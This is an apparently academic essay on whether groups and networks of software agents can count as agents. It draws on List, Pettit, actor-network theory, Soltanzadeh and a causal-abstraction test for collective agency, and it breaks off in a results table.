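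Premise 4 of the argument for the constitutive claim is that a network does something for a person's reason only if that person directs the network. This is doubtful if a committee can be an agent. One member may supply the reason for thinking that the tests passed and another the reason for thinking that the change is authorised, while neither directs the outcome. People still do all the reasoning in a committee, so the example does not rule out the weaker claim that some members of the group must be human.

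Pettit adds that a group which has agreed on a procedure can commit itself. If a woman tells a friend she intends to move to Leeds and then stays put, she might say she had misread her own feelings. A company that announces a new factory in Leeds cannot say it misread its own intention, because the authorised announcement, together with the members' willingness to go along with it, gave the company that intention. It could say it had changed its mind, unless it had promised not to. The same could be true of the purchasing network. If the negotiating agent writes to a supplier that the chain will take 400 machines, and the other agents treat this as settled, the message creates a plan for them all. If the paying agent ignores such messages, there is no common plan for the message to express.

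### Replacing the members with software

List thinks that companies and artificial systems can both be goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware. He borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures such as voting systems, which one can view as computations that people carry out. His view draws on the functionalist idea that different materials, such as living tissue, electronics or an organised set of people, can support the same kind of agency. List expects the boundaries between these materials to blur.

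Suppose A, B and C began as people, and the chain replaced them one at a time with programs that read the same files and voted the same way. The rule would stay the same, the votes could still split, and the group would release the same changes. If List's three conditions are all that agency requires, and the committee of people met them, it is difficult to say at which replacement the committee stopped being an agent. Anyone who thinks it stopped has to name something the people contributed besides their votes.

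List compares groups of people with artificial systems, but does not work through the case of a group whose members are all artificial. He notes that people are parts of a group agent, which cannot act unless some of them act, whereas people usually only design an artificial system and set it going. Replacing the committee members with software therefore changes the human role a good deal. The engineers who built A, B and C help cause what the committee does, but they are not members of it.

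Pettit seems less willing to allow such a group, because he defines group agency as something that human beings exercise together. He also requires the members to go along with the group intentionally, though not necessarily gladly. A man who takes a factory job because he would otherwise starve can still be a member of the company, as long as he foresees that doing as he is told will help it do what it does. The paying agent compares a sum with a budget, and may not foresee that doing so helps the group.

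Pettit's reason for this requirement is about people, though. We regard what we do for a group as something others could hold us responsible for, so he assumes that no automatic mechanism could coordinate us without our knowledge. He accepts that such mechanisms work in other species. Ants and bees are agents, and their colonies pursue goals even as nesting sites, food and enemies change, though no ant or bee has any choice about its part. Intentional acquiescence therefore seems to be how people form a group agent, not something every group agent needs. A network of programs might not need it either, if it is more like a beehive than a company.

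The comparison with bees has a weakness, because a colony's goals are its own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, and the purchasing network's may not be. But the same doubt applies to a single program. If one program can be an agent, List and Pettit's theory gives no reason to deny that several programs with the right organisation can together be one too.

### Acting together

Other philosophers begin with smaller cases, such as two sisters cooking dinner, and ask what makes this one thing that the sisters do together. Most look for the answer in what the sisters intend. Their puzzle, as Shussett describes it, is that a shared intention has to be more than a sum of individual intentions but also has to belong to each person who shares it.

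Michael Bratman explains the shared intention in terms of individual plans. Each sister intends that they cook the dinner, and each fits her plans to the other's. Their plans can differ as long as they mesh. One sister may be cooking to impress the guests and the other because she is hungry, but their plans would conflict if they needed the oven at different temperatures at the same time.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together make a joint commitment and so become what she calls a plural subject. Each person shows that she is ready to do her part. Each also knows that the others are ready, and knows that they know she is. On this view, someone who leaves halfway through a shared activity has broken a commitment that she could not cancel alone.

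John Searle holds that each sister has an intention of the form "we are cooking dinner" in her own head. He denies that this intention can be broken down into her intention to chop the onions and her beliefs about what her sister will do. He compares people in a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements as part of a ballet. An observer might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together.

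The purchasing agents, as described, do not satisfy any of these accounts, since no agent intends that the three of them restock the shops. Bratman's account would be the easiest for software to meet. Developers could give each agent the whole plan and have it adjust its part to what the others do, and a functionalist might count this as meshing intentions. It is less clear what would make a program jointly committed in Gilbert's sense. Agents can tell each other that they are ready, but a program that stops halfway may not have let anyone down. Searle's account would require the intention to be in a mind.

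If the agents cannot act jointly in any of these ways, they might still form a group agent. The rescuers on the beach acted jointly without being a group agent, and the reverse may also be possible. Shussett reports that List and Pettit allow group agents without a joint intention in certain circumstances. In their example of a terrorist organisation, some members may not even know that the others exist. In his more recent paper, Pettit says that the members of a group agent must in some sense act jointly when it acts. But he requires only that they go along with their parts, which is much less than Gilbert's joint commitment.

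### Are group agents fictions?

Many people would say that talk of what a company wants is a figure of speech. On this view, when a newspaper reports that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, it means that the managers, directors or shareholders intend this. List replies that social scientists cannot do without such talk. Economists explain what firms do, and some scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as rational agents. He argues that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property, and that we believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

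But a model can be useful without being literally true. An astronomer can treat a planet as a single point when she calculates its orbit, though planets are not points. An economist may likewise treat a firm as one profit-seeker because the arguments at its meetings rarely affect the price of its goods. List needs cases that we can't fully explain without the group's aims, and how many of these exist is partly an empirical question.

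The case with three conditions supports List's view. "The group decided to release the change" cannot be shorthand for what its members decided, because all three opposed release. A sceptic could offer a longer translation, that the agents cast certain votes and a rule turned them into a release. This works for a committee of three. For a company with 40,000 employees, nobody could write the translation down, and it would leave out that many other combinations of meetings, emails and votes would have had the same result. Dennett made a similar point about the Martians who saw only particles on Wall Street. But Dennett holds that agency consists in being successfully predictable as an agent, while List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, so List has to allow that a group might look purposeful without being an agent.

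The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. He answered French that actions always originate in the members, although the company shapes their intentions and carries them out. He later added that beliefs and purposes literally exist only in conscious minds, and that each person has their own mind. On his view, a company has purposes only metaphorically, in the sense that Searle's lawn is "thirsty", or because the law requires us to treat it as if it had them.

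List agrees that a company cannot act unless some of its members do, but he denies that this makes the company's actions theirs. Members can contribute to an action without being its agents. When A, B and C all oppose the release that their votes bring about, each is the origin only of its own votes, not of the release. Velasquez might say that the release originated with whoever wrote the rule, but this has the same problem as saying that the director ordered the dehumidifiers by signing a form a year earlier.

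His point about consciousness is harder to answer, because List's three conditions don't mention consciousness. If agency requires a conscious mind, companies don't act, and a committee of programs is even further from acting, since probably none of its members is conscious. But the same requirement would rule out every unconscious program working alone, so the dispute is about what agency is and has little to do with groups.

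### Reasoning borrowed from the members

Every corporation so far has relied on human reasoning. A company can respond to a customer's complaint of unfair treatment because an employee understands the complaint. Pettit calls an agent conversable if we can challenge what it does by giving it reasons. A reviewer of List's paper suggested that companies may be conversable only because their members are, in which case a group made of software would have no members who could give it that ability. List replied that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that software might do this by some other mechanism. He does not claim that anyone has built such software.

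That is a fair reply to someone who says a conversable group of programs is impossible, but it gives us no reason to think any existing network is one. List would also say that a group can have goals and act on them without being conversable, and that being conversable matters more for whether we can hold the group responsible. So the objection allows that a network could act without any human members, as long as we do not expect it to answer for what it does.

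Programs could already do some of what people do in Pettit's procedure, such as checking three votes for consistency, which takes a few lines of code. But if three human checkers learned that their rule was about to release a change they all opposed, they would probably stop and ask whether something was wrong with the rule. Pettit says that the members of a group remain ultimately in charge of it, and that matters in cases like this. A, B and C would release the change unless someone had designed them to notice such cases.

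The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that a real group agent must be able to criticise itself. According to Shussett, she requires the group to deliberate as a whole, from its own point of view, and thinks it makes sense to ask the group why it did something only if it meets this requirement. Three people who post their ballots to an office and never discuss them would fail her test. Three language-model agents that compared their votes, noticed that they all opposed the release, and changed the rule would come closer to passing it, if what they did amounted to deliberation.

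## Can agency be spread across people and things?

Davidson looked for agency in the minds of individual people, and List, Pettit and Rovane look for it in the organisation of groups. They all hold versions of the capacity view, on which agency depends on a thing's own features. Since the 1980s, some sociologists and philosophers of technology have defended a relational view, on which agency depends on a thing's relations to other things or its effects on them. If the relational view is right, the file that holds the hardware chain's monthly budget might be an agent, even though it has no goals and makes no judgements.

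### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The best-known relational view is actor-network theory, whose founders included the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) illustrated the theory with a failed attempt to farm scallops.

By the 1970s, overfishing, starfish and a run of hard winters had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, in Brittany, and the stock in St Brieuc Bay was falling too. Three marine biologists had seen Japanese growers hang netted bags in the sea, where scallop larvae attached themselves to a support and grew out of reach of predators. They wanted to try this at St Brieuc, but nobody knew whether larvae of the local species attached themselves to anything.

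The biologists told the fishermen's representatives that the stock was collapsing, and told other scientists that nobody had studied the species properly. Then they hung bags in the bay and learned by trial and error where to put them and what to fill them with. The larvae attached best where the tidal currents were weakest, and grew slowly on straw. In November 1974, about a hundred larvae were enough to persuade scientists at a meeting in Brest that the species does attach.

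The plan then failed. In later years the bags came up empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen took the young scallops that the biologists had laid in a protected part of the bay, even though the fishermen's elected representatives had supported the project.

Callon describes both failures in the same words. The larvae "refuse" to enter the bags, the fishermen disown their representatives, and both become "dissidents". He was following his rule of generalised symmetry, which requires an observer to use the same vocabulary for the technical and social sides of a dispute. He also compares the attached larvae to votes. The biologists counted a few larvae and then spoke for all the scallops in the bay, just as delegates speak for all the fishermen after ballots are counted. In both cases, those who were not counted might not do what their spokesmen had promised.

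The rule has some merit. Someone who explained the failure only by the fishermen's greed would leave out the empty bags, and the biologists depended on the scallops at least as much as on the fishermen. But Callon does not claim that the scallops had reasons. When he writes that they want to survive, he adds in brackets that it does not matter what mechanisms explain this. He also says that he could have used any number of other vocabularies, and that his account is no more valid than one written in any of them. A biologist who thinks that larvae drift passively into the bags could accept every event he describes.

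Latour gave the theory the criterion that an actor is anything that makes some difference to a state of affairs. He suggested finding out what difference a thing makes by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without an automatic door closer, the owner of a building would have to hire a porter or teach every visitor to shut the door. In the hardware chain, someone would have to check each order against a limit without the budget file, so the file is an actor by this criterion. The wet weather is also an actor by this criterion, since the forecasting agent would not have raised its estimate without it.

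### Who speaks for the scallops?

Not all sociologists of science welcomed Callon's account of the scallops. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* reports that Harry Collins had worked by the rule that a sociologist should treat the natural world as though it did not affect our perception of it. The rule keeps sociologists from explaining a scientist's belief simply by saying that it is true. Callon seemed to break it by using the scallops to help explain what the scientists came to believe.

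In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) objected that treating people and things equally hides who knows about the scallops and who speaks for them. Callon knew that the scallops had refused the bags because biologists counted larvae and reported the result. If he repeats their report, he takes the scientists' word for what nature is like, which sociologists of science had been trying not to do. If he speaks for the scallops himself, he needs to know as much about shellfish as the biologists. Collins and Yearley also thought that Latour's account of the door closer brought back technical determinism, the idea that machines shape society by themselves.

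Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that only their approach offered a way out of the difficulty. They argued that Collins and Yearley assumed either nature or society must explain what scientists believe, whereas actor-network theory treats both as outcomes of the dispute. Callon had laid the groundwork for this answer in 1986, arguing that sociologists disagree about classes, interests and norms as much as biologists disagree about shellfish, so they have no right to treat society as settled and use it to explain everything else. What we know about the fishermen also comes from spokesmen, who were proved wrong on Christmas Eve.

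This is a fair reply to the charge of favouring nature, but it does not remove the difference between fishermen and scallops. Someone could ask a fisherman why he took his boat out that night. He might say that he needed the money, or that he had never agreed to the plan, and the biologists could argue with him. Nobody can have this exchange with a scallop, so Anscombe's question "Why?" marks a difference that Callon's vocabulary leaves out.

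Collins and Yearley's objection also applies to software. If an engineer reports that the purchasing network "decided" to buy dehumidifiers, she is speaking for the network, and we should ask how she knows. She may have found a message in which one agent proposed the purchase and another agreed, or she may have seen only the lorry that delivered the dehumidifiers.

### Scanners, brakes and an Airbus

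The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that agency always comes from people and technology together. One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan may show that a child will have a serious illness. The parents then face a decision that they would not have had without the scanner, though the scanner itself does not decide anything. On views of this kind, agency is hybrid, meaning that it belongs to a combination of people and technology and to no part of it alone.

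One might answer that the scanner only gives the parents a new choice, and that they still do the choosing. Verbeek can reply that the scan also affects how they choose. By presenting the unborn child as a patient with a condition, it influences which reasons the parents consider. This makes their decision depend heavily on the scanner, but many things influence our reasons without sharing in our decisions, such as a friend's illness or a sleepless night.

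The German sociologist Werner Rammert wanted to keep Latour's even-handedness while distinguishing a hammer from an autopilot, which he thought Latour's "flattened" concept of agency failed to do. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, sorted technical objects into five levels:

- Passive objects, such as a hammer, move only when something outside moves them.
- Semi-active ones, such as a record player, do one thing by themselves.
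- Reactive ones, such as an adaptive heating system, respond to feedback.
- Proactive ones, such as a car's stability control, start their own programs.
- Cooperative ones, such as a group of mobile robots, coordinate with each other.

A brake can belong to any of these levels. A simple mechanical brake is passive, and adding a small motor makes it semi-active. If it also measures its own effect, it is reactive. The brakes on a high-speed train are proactive because they monitor the train and start braking by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels communicate, they are cooperative. Rammert thinks that describing the lowest two or three levels in terms of agency adds nothing new, since the ordinary language of mechanics is enough. The term becomes useful when the parts of a system can behave in more than one way and look for information to help them choose what to do.

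He also proposed a scale of agency for both people and machines. At the bottom, a thing merely has effects. Above that, it can choose between options. At the top, people use the language of belief and intention to interpret or control what it does. People do not always act at the top of this scale. A bank clerk may hand over five 100-euro notes out of habit, while a cash machine checks the customer's identity and credit, varies the number of notes, and stops if it detects misuse.

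Rammert's top level is the least convincing. A man who says his printer hates him is using the vocabulary of intention to interpret what it does. Dennett would ask whether this interpretation helps the man predict the next paper jam, but Rammert looks at how people use the words, and people use them rather freely.

Rammert concludes that the unit of action is the whole mixture of people, machines and programs. The main example is a flight that takes about 200 tourists to Tenerife. The pilot depends on a co-pilot and on controllers on the ground, and the airline chose the route and the departure time. The autopilot corrects the height, speed and direction for most of the journey, and the automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening. According to Rammert, we say that the pilot flies the tourists there only because we ignore everything else that contributed.

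The example shows that many things contribute to a flight, but we can describe what each one did without positing one large agent. The pilot flew the aircraft, the airline ran the service, and the autopilot held the course. By Feinberg's accordion effect, "taking the tourists to Tenerife" can describe what the pilot did or what the airline did. To show that the mixture itself acted, Rammert would need to identify something it did that we cannot divide among its parts in this way.

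### Must people be in the network?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has studied how people work with intelligent machines, accepts that agency depends on networks but denies that people and things have the same kind. Cole (1997), in *Re: Tucson reports*, passed on a colleague's summary of a talk in which she argued that artefacts have agency only as part of networks of activity that include human agents, and that any agency the artefacts have, or seem to have, comes from the people. She added that defining agency so that people and machines have the same kind would be morally and politically unwise.

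Suchman's view is weaker than the constitutive claim because it requires humans in the network but not a human at its centre. Nobody directed the three purchasing agents, but an engineer had written their instructions, a supplier's staff answered their messages, and customers were going to take the machines home. Suchman could therefore allow the agents some derived agency, which the constitutive claim does not allow.

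The two views differ further if the people leave. Suppose the chain and its suppliers close, but someone forgets to switch off the software, and for a year the negotiating agent goes on exchanging offers with the suppliers' programs. No goods move, and nobody reads the messages. Suchman's view implies that the agents no longer have any agency, though they do exactly what they did when the shops were open. This may sound odd, but a banknote also stops being money when everyone stops accepting it, even if the paper does not change. However, if agency means pursuing a goal by responding to circumstances, the negotiating agent still has it, because it still turns down high offers.

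Her warning about politics does not help us decide whether machines have the same kind of agency as people. It may be unwise to say that they do, perhaps because companies would then blame their machines, but that would be a reason to be careful about what we say even if the claim were true.

In *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) offer a compromise for designers of these networks. They agree that machines form no intentions of their own, and so lack agency in that sense, but they think designers need a word for how much a machine can influence the people around it. They assess this by what the machine can do, how freely it can do it, and how well it can interact with others. A temperature sensor rates low on all three, but a program that poses as a person to post propaganda on Twitter rates high, even though it has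 no political opinions.

### The radar and the army

In 2024 the philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh raised a problem about where a hybrid ends. If a soldier uses a radar system to look for incoming missiles, and agency belongs only to the combination, then only the pair is an agent. But the pair reports to a commander who has an anti-missile system, and together they make up a unit, so by the same reasoning only the unit is an agent. The unit in turn belongs to an army, which fights alongside its allies. Each time we notice a larger hybrid, the smaller one loses its agency, until the only agent left is too large for its agency to explain anything useful. Soltanzadeh adds that courts would have little use for such an agent, because they have to hold individual people liable.

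The argument depends on the words "to no part of it alone". Anyone who applies them to parts of every size has to accept that only the largest hybrid acts. A follower of Verbeek could apply them only to single people and single devices, so that the pair, the unit and the army are all agents while the soldier and the radar are not. But it is hard to think of a good explanation for why a soldier would lose her agency when paired with a radar if the pair keeps its agency when it joins a unit.

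Other relational views avoid this problem more easily. Rammert calls the mixture of people and things on the Airbus the unit of action, but he also ascribes levels of agency to its parts. Soltanzadeh reads actor-network theory as giving agency only to the whole network, as do Engen and colleagues. But in Callon's story the larvae, the starfish and the fishermen are all actors, and he does not suggest that only the bay as a whole acted.

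Soltanzadeh's own solution is to let agency exist at several levels at once. The radar is an agent because it affects what the soldier believes is in the sky. The soldier and radar together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes. The commander is an agent because he decides to fire. The unit is also an agent because it shoots down missiles, which changes what both armies do next. We can study any one level without denying that agency exists at the others.

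This counts the soldier as an agent, but it also counts many other things. The combination of the soldier and her left boot, for example, affects what the commander believes, because the soldier does. We could exclude such cases by requiring a combination to have effects that its parts would not have separately. But a traffic jam can stop an ambulance in a way that no single car could, so the jam would still be an agent. List and Pettit exclude both combinations because neither has goals of its own. Soltanzadeh cannot adopt their condition without going back to asking what an agent has in itself.

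### Agency as impact

He does not want to go back, because he thinks that the capacity view explains human dealings with machines badly. People often reason with the help of maps, radar and other devices, so their reasoning is not a capacity that they have on their own. Relying on machines can also weaken it. And a person has many capacities at the same time. Someone watching a screen is able to notice a mistake and intervene, but she is also able to feel afraid, get tired and lose concentration, and a theory that attends only to her reason cannot tell us which of these will decide what she does. (Soltanzadeh uses the same points against standards that demand human control.)

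These are good reasons not to assume that people will reason well just because they can. They are weaker as objections to the capacity view itself. That view doesn't depend on predicting how anyone will behave, because a person can have a capacity without using it, as a pianist does when too tired to play.

Soltanzadeh proposes defining an agent by its impact rather than its capacities. To count, the impact has to play a part in the actions and decisions of the people who ascribe agency. An asteroid that strikes a planet outside the Milky Way is therefore not an agent, and neither is an alien hermit who spends its life on a remote planet thinking about its solitude, however well it thinks.

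Whether something is an agent also varies with the situation. An ultrasound scanner is an agent when a doctor relies on its image to make a diagnosis, but not when a colleague looks at the same image and ignores it. Soltanzadeh says the same about people. If one company adopts a technician's ideas about responsible product design and another disregards them, her status as an agent differs between the two.

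The technician is a harder case than the scanner. At both companies she notices a danger, thinks of a remedy and writes to her manager. The second manager deletes the message, which makes her ineffective, but it seems wrong to say she did less than at the first company. Soltanzadeh himself allows that the capacity view suits human rights, which a person should have whether or not anyone listens to her.

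Under Soltanzadeh's definition, nobody has to direct an agent or belong to the same network, but the agent must affect somebody. The forgotten programs that trade offers for a year without consequences would not be agents, because they play no part in anyone's life. If one of them ran up a large electricity bill, it would presumably become an agent when the bill arrived. Soltanzadeh and Suchman agree that agency needs people, but for Soltanzadeh those people need only be affected by the agent.

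### Six channels

On this account, the more impact something has, the more agency it has. If friends on holiday discuss which way to walk and one of them usually gets her way, she has the most agency in the group. In most systems the parts do different jobs, which makes them harder to compare, so Soltanzadeh lists six channels through which something can have an impact. The hardware chain has examples of all six.

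| Channel | What happens through it | Example in the hardware chain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Someone forms an intention for the system to carry out | The director wants full shelves |
| Sensation | Something gathers information | The tills record recent sales |
| Evaluation | Something processes the information so that it can guide a decision | The forecasting agent raises its estimate |
| Action | Something changes the state of the world, with or without intending to | The paying agent sends the deposit |
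| Design | Someone determines what the system can do and how people have to work with it | The engineer writes the agents' instructions |
| Regulation | People deliberately set norms, from office rules to treaties | The finance department sets a spending limit |

The first four occur while people are using a system, and only action is essential to every system. A surgeon's diagnosis changes nothing for the patient until somebody operates. Design and regulation usually happen earlier and elsewhere, so we notice them only if we look at a longer period. Soltanzadeh thinks that people can have a high degree of agency through design and regulation even where machines do most of the work.

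People have traditionally attributed the most agency to whoever sets the goal. A commander who orders a soldier to shoot down an aircraft has more agency than the soldier or the missile, because they carry out his intention. Soltanzadeh argues that AI can reverse this ranking. If a commander accepts whatever target the system identifies, the system has more impact than he does, and so more agency, even though he gives the order. Likewise, the forecasting agent probably has more agency than the director, because he has hardly thought about stock since last year.

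This is the most useful part of the theory, because it directs attention from the person who signs to whatever determines what she signs. But it gives us no way to compare one channel with another. The order for dehumidifiers required the forecast, the director's approval, the engineer's instructions and enough money in the budget. When each of several things was necessary, asking which had the most impact may be like asking whether the length or the width contributes more to the area of a carpet. It is more useful to ask how a small change in each would have affected the order. A slightly different forecast would have changed the quantity, but slightly more enthusiasm from the director would have made no difference.

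### Is a die an agent?

Soltanzadeh accepts that a die is an agent when someone uses it to make a decision, such as what to wear or where to go. Suppose a woman lists six restaurants, rolls a four and goes to the fourth. The die affected her evening, but it formed no intention, gathered no information about the restaurants and evaluated none of them. That leaves action as the channel for its impact, in the broad sense in which anything that changes the state of affairs acts.

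Assigning degrees of agency has even odder results. If a commander who always accepts the system's target has less agency than the system, then a woman who always obeys her die should have less agency over dinner than the die. Yet she wrote the list of restaurants, and if the one she rolls is closed, she will roll again or go home and make an omelette, while the die will do nothing. Soltanzadeh could reply that writing the list is goal setting and gives her some agency. That is true, but once the list exists, the outcome depends entirely on the die, so the die still ranks above her even though only she is trying to get dinner.

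By this definition, the weather qualifies as an agent even more clearly than the die does. If rain keeps the woman at home, it has played a part in her decision, and the definition doesn't require an agent to have a mind or a purpose. Rain that floods a cellar would be an agent too, since the owner will spend the weekend clearing up the damage. The definition therefore fails to make the distinction we began with, between an order that a network placed and a flood that merely happened.

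A casino inspector has good reason to care more about a loaded die than about what the players intend. She could explain why by saying that the die affects who wins, and would lose nothing by not calling it an agent. Calling a die an agent may still be useful for some purposes.

### A different question

This would not much trouble Soltanzadeh, because he is redesigning the concept of agency, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, and does not claim to have discovered what agency really is. He wants a concept that helps explain how people and machines interact and helps guide the governance of technology. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, also defines agency by its effects, and says that such a concept describes action from the outside more than it explains it. Callon, as we saw, regarded his vocabulary as one choice among many.

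So these theories mostly do not contradict the constitutive claim. A Kantian could agree that the scallops, the die and the budget file all made a difference, and add that none of them did anything for a reason. Two people might know every fact about the dehumidifier order, including what each program would have done if the forecast had been dry, and still disagree about whether the budget file was an agent. They would expect the same things to happen the next night and would disagree only because they meant different things by "agent".

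Schreiber tries to narrow the gap. He argues that agency is more than causality because an agent must be the author of its effects, meaning both their cause and their occasion. This author need not be a person. If he could explain what makes something an author without making it a person, he would be answering the same question as Davidson. But he also allows that processes and structures can be authors in this sense when they shape their surroundings, which would include rivers.

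One argument in this literature does bear on the constitutive claim without changing what "agent" means. Rammert describes Edwin Hutchins's study of a navigation team on a warship that had to enter San Diego harbour with a damaged navigation system. One sailor looked for landmarks, another measured angles, and a third drew lines on a chart. They adapted to each other until they had a workable division of labour that nobody had planned. The sailors reasoned throughout, but the reasoning that located the ship was spread across them, their instruments and the chart.

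Like the committee of checkers, the team is evidence against the premise that someone has to be in charge, since no single sailor directed the reasoning that turned the ship. The case does not show that a network can do without people, because a chart and a protractor cannot locate anything unless someone uses them. Unlike the chart, the purchasing agents keep calculating when no one is present. But calling them part of a hybrid does not answer the Kantian's question of whether their calculations amount to weighing reasons.

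## How can one test whether several agents behave as one?

We can test whether the purchasing network's three agents behave as a single buyer would by changing their circumstances and seeing what they order. A Kantian and an actor-network theorist could agree on the result, even though they may never agree on whether the network acted. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this idea into a mathematical test. It defines a group as a collective agent to the extent that we can predict what the group does by treating it as one rational agent with a goal. This applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups, with exact rules about which predictions have to come true.

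### Three programs or one buyer

Suppose we write two models of the purchasing network. The detailed model includes all three agents, their messages and the budget. The simple model has a single buyer who wants full shelves at the lowest cost. The simple model can replace the detailed one only if both produce the same orders, including after we change something. A record of past orders is not enough to show this. If it has rained every night since the chain installed the system, a network that always buys dehumidifiers will have placed the same orders as a buyer who wants them because of the rain. To tell them apart, we have to give the network a dry forecast.

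Jørgensen and colleagues write the detailed model as a causal game, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Some variables are decisions, some are chance events such as the weather, and some are utilities, which measure how well an agent has done by its own standard. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, which specifies what it would do in each situation. Under their main definition, a policy is rational if it is what game theorists call a best response, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected utility given all the other mechanisms.

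Causal abstraction is the relation that has to hold between the two models. It requires two translations. One, written τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by combining a set of messages and payments into one order. The other, written ω, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that we can translate,

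τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simple model after ω(y)

If the outcomes are uncertain, their probabilities must be the same on both sides. One possible y is to change nothing, so the simple model must also predict the network's undisturbed behaviour. In a strong abstraction, we can bring about every possible change to the simple model by changing the detailed one.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that agents with the same goal can fail this test. Suppose the forecasting and negotiating agents can each use an old or a new message format, and both want the network to gain as much as possible. The network gains 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If they start with the old format, neither can improve anything by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent who controlled both would choose the new format. The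 detailed model therefore allows two outcomes and the simple model only one, so the pair fails. The pair passes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, so whether two programs count as one agent can depend on how they reason about each other.

### Agents that want nothing

We can describe anything as rational if we are free to choose its goal. If we say that a doorstop is indifferent between all possible outcomes, then whatever it does is rational, because nothing else would be better for it. This description fits any behavior, so we can't use it to predict what the doorstop will do.

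Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish trivial from non-trivial agents. Something is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if its policy meets that standard whatever the other mechanisms are. It is a non-trivial agent if, in addition, its policy differs between at least two settings of those mechanisms. If S is what it does, O is what it observes, and c and c′ are the two settings, then

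P(S | O) in setting c ≠ P(S | O) in setting c′

The policy itself has to differ, not just the behaviour. The paying agent may pay a £900 invoice and refuse a £9 million one under the same policy. But if it learns from experience and becomes stricter once suppliers start padding their invoices, it might refuse a £900 invoice that it would once have paid, because its policy has changed.

The doorstop fails this requirement, but the definition still includes some things it probably shouldn't. A wooden door that swells in a wet climate responds differently to the same push, so it counts as a non-trivial agent if we say it is indifferent to everything. We also need to choose a goal that rules out some of the things the door might do.

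### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning programs learn from rewards. A common type, called actor-critic, has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is to be accurate. The actor chooses an action, and its goal is to get the highest prediction from the critic.

Suppose the hardware chain uses such a program to decide each day whether to advertise on the radio or in the newspaper. The program receives a reward when the shops meet the day's sales target. Radio adverts make the shops busy on 75% of days, and newspaper adverts on 25%. The shops meet the target on 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones. An accurate critic will predict a success rate of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for the radio and 0.35 for the newspaper, so the actor will choose the radio.

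Neither part has the goal of selling anything. The critic would do just as well if the shops never met the target, provided it predicted this. The actor would do even better if the critic's predictions were always far too high. But together they choose the advert that is most likely to meet the target, and they keep doing so when circumstances change. If the newspaper moved the adverts to its front page and they filled the shops on 95% of days, the critic's prediction for the newspaper would rise to 0.77 and the actor would switch to it, as would an agent who simply wanted to meet the target.

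Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this holds for any such probabilities in a simple version with two actions and two states of the world. A model with one agent that maximises the reward is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic. Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the system could be seen this way, but had not explained why. The proof solves a puzzle about incentives. Neither part seems to have any incentive to affect the state of the world, which here means how busy the shops are, when incentives are read from a diagram in a standard way. The system as a whole clearly does, so someone who inspected the parts separately would miss this incentive.

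The example also helps with the problem that a belief and a desire in different agents do not make up a reason. The critic has the nearest thing to a belief and the actor has the nearest thing to a desire, but the pair adjusts to changes as a single agent that had both would. This is evidence that they are one agent, and it does not presuppose that they are.

This evidence is limited because the proof assumes that the critic has finished learning. An untrained critic might lead the actor to choose worthless adverts. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic. If the newspaper's sales staff hacked the critic to make it overrate their adverts, the actor would choose the newspaper, whereas an agent who wanted sales and could see what each advert achieved would not.

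### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also applied their test to simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. They asked whether one could predict the results by treating each country as an agent with the utility

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A measures what the country gains by polluting, B how quickly the gains run out, and D how much it suffers from everyone's pollution. If every country gives its best response to the others, then

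Q = ½ × (sum of A/B over all countries) ÷ (1 + sum of D/B over all countries)

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

If two countries have A = 10, B = 1 and D = 0.5, total emissions are ½ × 20 ÷ 2 = 5, and each country emits 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If a campaign in the second country then makes its citizens less keen on polluting, so that its A falls to 6, total emissions fall to 4. The first country's emissions rise to 3 and the second's fall to 1.

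The rise in the first country's pollution is the most interesting prediction, because nobody did anything to its citizens. An agent that weighs its gains against the total damage will pollute more when its neighbour pollutes less. If the first country's pollution had stayed at 2.5, that would count against treating the two countries as agents with these goals.

The simulation had five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each citizen's utility had the same form as a country's, but with different numbers. Jørgensen and colleagues tried three ways for a country to decide. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments between them remove any reason to lie, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country takes the middle vote. With a random dictator, it follows the preferences of one citizen drawn by lot.

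They then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to convert these changes into a new value of A/B for each country. They tested the predictions on 500 new sets of changes and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

| How each country decides | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Difference |
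|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
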